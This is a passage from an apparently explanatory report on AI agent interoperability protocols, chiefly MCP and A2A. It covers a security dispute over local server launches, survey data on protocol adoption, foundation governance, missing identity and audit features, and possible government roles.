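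Anthropic's position is reasonable for a programmer who types the command into a file on a personal laptop. The feature exists to start programs, and an attacker who can edit that file can probably do damage in other ways. The position is weaker for a website that lets visitors add a tool server through a form. If the site copies the form into the configuration, a stranger's command runs on the company's machine. The site's developer made the mistake, but a safer default in the official code would have prevented it on every such site.

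The November 2025 version had already addressed part of the risk. It calls for the user's explicit consent before a client installs or runs a local server, according to Auth0's *Model Context Protocol Nov 2025 Specification Update* (2026). Consent helps against an installation the user did not expect, but less so when the user wants the server and cannot tell what the command does.

Requiring manifests would have stopped every existing local server from launching until its author published one. Bucknall and colleagues argue that this disruption will grow with each new server, which makes the dispute their best example of security becoming harder to add. The example is slightly unclear, because Anthropic denied that there was a flaw and did not merely call the repair too disruptive.

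Model Context Protocol's roadmap, last updated on 16 November 2026, includes a plan for local servers to use the same web-style messages as remote ones. Server authors will have to update their servers for that change anyway, which may soon give the maintainers an easier opportunity to introduce manifests. The roadmap does not list manifests among its planned work.

### How quickly servers adopted the stateless version

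Wang and colleagues set out mainly to measure uptake of the July 2026 version. They randomly sampled 1,000 remote servers from about 31,000 eligible entries in the official registry and sent each a discovery request in the new format and a handshake in the old one, without logging in or using any tools. The panel also showed how many servers became unreachable within a month.

| What the server's replies showed | 24 October 2026 | 24 November 2026 |
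|---|---|---|
| Old protocol only | 499 | 400 |
| Both | 98 | 123 |
| New protocol only | 29 | 26 |
| Nothing, because it required a login | 292 | 275 |
| Nothing, because it was unreachable | 40 | 119 |
| Nothing, for other reasons | 42 | 57 |

In October, 499 of the 626 servers whose protocol could be identified (79.7%) showed only the old one. In November, 400 of 549 did (72.9%). The margin of error is wide because many servers in the registry share a host. Allowing for this, Wang and colleagues put the November share between 59% and 82%.

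#### Why the falling number of observable servers matters

Only 27 servers upgraded, all by adding the new protocol alongside the old, although the two percentages alone could suggest that 99 did. Another 77 servers on the old protocol stopped giving a usable response, mostly because they were unreachable, and five that had not responded in October turned out to use the old protocol.

The share of servers on the old protocol can fall when old servers go offline, even if nobody upgrades. But among the 540 servers observable in both months, the share still fell from 78.1% to 73.1%, so most of the decline came from upgrades. However, 16 of the 27 upgrades, or about 3 of the 5 percentage points, were under one domain.

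The decline could also partly reverse. Of the old-protocol servers that vanished, 46 were on the host with the faulty connection. If they had been online and unchanged in November, the overall share would have been 75.0%.

Some of the 27 may not have upgraded that month. In October, 17 of them, including all 16 under the one domain, required a login in response to the new request, so they may already have supported the new protocol. Leaving out every server that responded this way gives 10 upgrades among 386 servers (2.6%), compared with 27 among 422 (6.4%). Half of the remaining old servers would upgrade in about ten months at a steady 6.4% a month, but would take more than two years at 2.6%. One month of data is not enough to establish either rate, and Wang and colleagues plan another round for late December.

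The old handshake also shows which earlier version a server supports. Of the 523 servers that completed it in November 2026, 185 (35%) used a version older than the one from November 2025, so they had not adopted changes that were a year old. Seventeen of them still used the first version.

A client that supported only the new protocol would have failed to connect to most of the observable servers, so Wang and colleagues advise client makers to keep supporting the old one. Real Python (2026) reports that a server built with the new Python SDK accepts both old and new clients without extra setup. Supporting both protocols protects users from disruption, but it also means that operators who do nothing lose very little, as was true of the owners of unencrypted websites before browsers began to warn visitors.

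These figures are about message formats and provide little information about security. The improved authorisation rules matter for servers that require a login, which the researchers could not observe.

### Who decides

Two lead maintainers have the final say over MCP and serve for life unless they step down. Below them, six core maintainers decide technical questions. Anyone can contribute, but Bucknall and colleagues found that only the lead maintainers can propose changes to the project's governance, and that all eight lead and core maintainers worked for companies in the top tier of the Agentic AI Foundation.

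Anthropic gave MCP to this foundation in December 2025. The foundation is part of the Linux Foundation, which hosts many open-source projects. Its charter caps the top tier at eight members, and as of October 2026 these were the same eight as at its launch: AWS, Anthropic, Block, Bloomberg, Cloudflare, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. Each appoints one person to the governing board and one to the technical committee. The next tier shares a single seat on the board, and the remaining members have none.

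For the foundation's first three years, Anthropic, Block and OpenAI, which contributed its first projects, can each veto a change to the charter, an expansion of the top tier or a new project. Bucknall and colleagues found neither the cap nor this veto in comparable Linux Foundation projects. They do not claim that anyone has abused these powers.

They contrast this with the IETF, where a committee of ten randomly chosen participants appoints most of the leaders, and participants can start a process to remove a leader. The IETF is less open in practice than on paper, since the most influential tenth of contributors wrote 32% to 42% of its draft standards in the 2010s.

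Concentrated control can speed up or delay changes to a protocol. A small group could agree to drop sessions despite the disruption, while a large committee might have debated the change for years. The same group could also refuse a security measure that its members' employers found inconvenient, and outsiders would have no formal way to overrule it.

The Agentic AI Foundation now also oversees A2A, the main protocol for communication between agents. Google released A2A in April 2025, version 1.0 followed in April 2026, and the protocol joined the foundation that August. Having both leading protocols under one foundation may make it easier to develop compatible identity rules for them, but it also leaves companies with fewer places to take a rival design.

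Public bodies are at an earlier stage. In February 2026, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) launched an initiative to support industry-led standards, open-source protocols and research on agent security and identity. NIST's *Announcing the "AI Agent Standards Initiative" for Interoperable and Secure Innovation* invited comments on security by March and on identity by April. In October, Bucknall and colleagues could list only two results, a paper on identity and the request for comments on security. They also report that the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), a United Nations agency, has begun developing standards for agents.

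The IETF's work has had more direct influence. MCP's maintainers already use an IETF draft for client registration and plan to coordinate with two IETF groups on agent identity.

### What the protocols cannot express

Kang and Diponegoro (2026), in *Governance Gaps in Agent Interoperability Protocols*, asked whether the protocols could support a group of agents that makes decisions together. They checked the specifications of five protocols for six features:

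- rules for admitting and removing members
- structured debate
- voting
- a record of minority views
- set conditions for referring a decision to a person
- a tamper-evident log from which someone could reconstruct the decision

A protocol got two points for full support of a feature and one for partial support. MCP and A2A each scored 1 out of 12, and the highest score among the five protocols was 2. None of them even partially supported voting, minority views or referral to a person.

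In their example, five agents must decide whether a system meets a company's rules. One agent objects that nobody has shown that the stored data is encrypted. The agents can send this objection as ordinary text, but the protocol does not identify it as an objection. Software from another supplier would receive no signal that it needs an answer or belongs in the final record.

The low scores partly reflect what Kang and Diponegoro chose to count. They counted voting, for example, which most agents that call a weather service don't need. MCP lets a server ask a person for input, but they gave no credit for that because the protocol does not define when a decision must go to a person. They also assessed MCP before the July 2026 version, which removed sessions. MCP's single point was for audit, partly because sessions kept a record of the connection's state. The new version describes a common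 way to label related requests so that logs can connect them, but this does not make a log tamper-evident.

Shared infrastructure needs the missing membership rules and logs more than it needs voting. Agents from several companies that write to one memory store need a common way to establish who may write, who has lost that right and who changed an entry. Each company can build this for its own agents, but the separate systems may not work together.

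Kang and Diponegoro want researchers to design such features soon, before incompatible versions spread. A2A allows anyone to add them as extensions, but nobody had done so by June 2026. Kang and Diponegoro treat this absence as a gap to fill, but it might equally mean that few companies have agents that need to make decisions together. In that case, setting a standard now would repeat FIPA's mistake of regulating an activity that barely exists.

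### The case for fixing identity and security early

Bucknall and colleagues expect security to be as hard to add to agent protocols later as it was to add to the internet, but they say they have not measured whether MCP already has a security deficit. The evidence on registration and the slow uptake in the panel make their warning more credible, although neither shows that attackers have benefited.

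Chan and colleagues give a similar warning about lock-in and explain what identity standards would do. Identity binding links an agent's actions to a legally responsible person or company, though not necessarily in public. Certification lets others check claims about an agent, such as which tools it can use. Both could help a business decide whether to deal with an unfamiliar agent and whom to pursue if something goes wrong.

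They also suggest standardising some protections before others. Some, such as the ability to undo an agent's actions, help the first company that adopts them. Credentials that identify an agent are useless until others recognise them, so they need a common standard much sooner. Tools for complex agreements between agents can wait until agents can make such agreements.

By that test, work on identity standards is already late. According to MCP's November roadmap, the authorisation rules assume that a person with a web browser is present to give consent. Increasingly, the caller is an agent acting for someone absent, or an agent that starts others and should give them less authority than it has. Existing servers use pasted access keys and long-lived credentials, which a thief can use while they remain valid. The maintainers plan to finish a method that ties a credential to a secret key, so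 that a stolen credential is useless without the key, and to define how a user delegates authority to an agent. The working group for this was still forming in November 2026.

Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026), in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, written for Australia's industry department, also list agent identity standards among the missing pieces that other protections depend on. They point out that a company can control all its own agents but loses that power once they deal with agents from elsewhere. Dey and Viradecha (2026), in *Infrastructure for the Agentic Web*, found no settled way for an agent created on one platform to prove its identity and reputation on another. They studied a single platform closely, so their paper is better evidence that the problem exists than of how common it is.

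### The case for letting practice lead

MCP's history is the strongest argument for waiting to make standards compulsory. If a standards body had mandated the 2024 design, companies might still be building session stores to comply with it. The maintainers could change the design because the rules were voluntary and they could see the results.

Security knowledge is also changing quickly. Bucknall and colleagues note that tool poisoning exploits weaknesses in the models, which developers update every few months. A detailed rule about filtering tool descriptions might be obsolete by the time a committee approved it. This argument is much weaker for identity, because servers will need to identify callers however good the models become.

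Alan Chan, also the lead author of *Infrastructure for AI Agents*, argues in *What Role Should Governments Play in Providing AI Agent Infrastructure?* that companies have good economic reason to build spending limits, previews and undo functions, because people will prefer agents they can control. Websites, in Chan's view, will want to tell useful agents from harmful ones. Chan expects large technology firms to take security seriously to protect their reputations, but accepts that they may spend too little on it because many customers do not notice the difference.

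The argument is least convincing where the benefit goes to others. Chan gives the example of a system that would combine anonymised reports from many companies to spot a widespread failure. A shared list of recalled skills is similar. A company that reports a bad skill has to do the work and may face some embarrassment, while most of the benefit goes to other users, including its competitors.

### What governments could do

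Chan sees only one task that clearly requires governments, which is to let agents' official identity documents be verified against government systems. For security, compatibility and fair treatment of rival agents, Chan recommends monitoring first. If private efforts fail, governments could bring companies together, regulate them or set up institutions to provide what is missing.

Bucknall and colleagues are more worried about delay. They suggest that agencies and large companies could require verified tool servers for critical work, as the US government once required encrypted websites, but they do not propose that governments write the protocols. Official SDKs could warn users about unverified servers, and free tools could make verification cheap. These measures all require a definition of "verified", which the MCP specification does not yet provide.

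The two positions are closer than they appear. NIST could bring companies together now to agree on what a verified server must prove, without deciding how each product checks it. The government could require verification for its purchases later, once at least two independent products had shown that the definition worked. The main risk is that a voluntary process produces papers while pasting in access keys becomes normal practice. An agency could guard against this by announcing early when it will stop buying products that rely on pasted keys.

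### Skills and memory have fewer common rules

Skills and plugins already have common packaging formats, but companies still have no shared way to recall them. In October 2026, the Agentic AI Foundation had six projects: MCP, A2A, the AGENTS.md format for instructions to coding agents, and three pieces of software. Neither the Agent Skills format nor any format for memory was among them.

Memory is more fragmented. Dey and Viradecha cite a count of 21 agent frameworks that support memory, with three ways of hosting it. This variety does little harm while each store serves one company's agents, and it lets developers find out which design works. It becomes a problem when a company changes suppliers or wants to share memory entries with a partner.

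Most of these differences can wait, because developers can write converters later for file layouts, search methods or the wording of summaries. But if the original system never recorded who wrote an entry or which other entries it came from, a converter cannot recover that information. A company that switches memory systems in 2028 could have years of notes whose origins nobody can trace.

A useful early standard for memory could therefore have just four fields, for the writer, the date, the sources and whether someone has withdrawn the entry. It should not specify how a system chooses which sources to record, because a committee that standardised memory two years ago might well have picked the sensible-looking rule that Chae and colleagues later found to miss errors.
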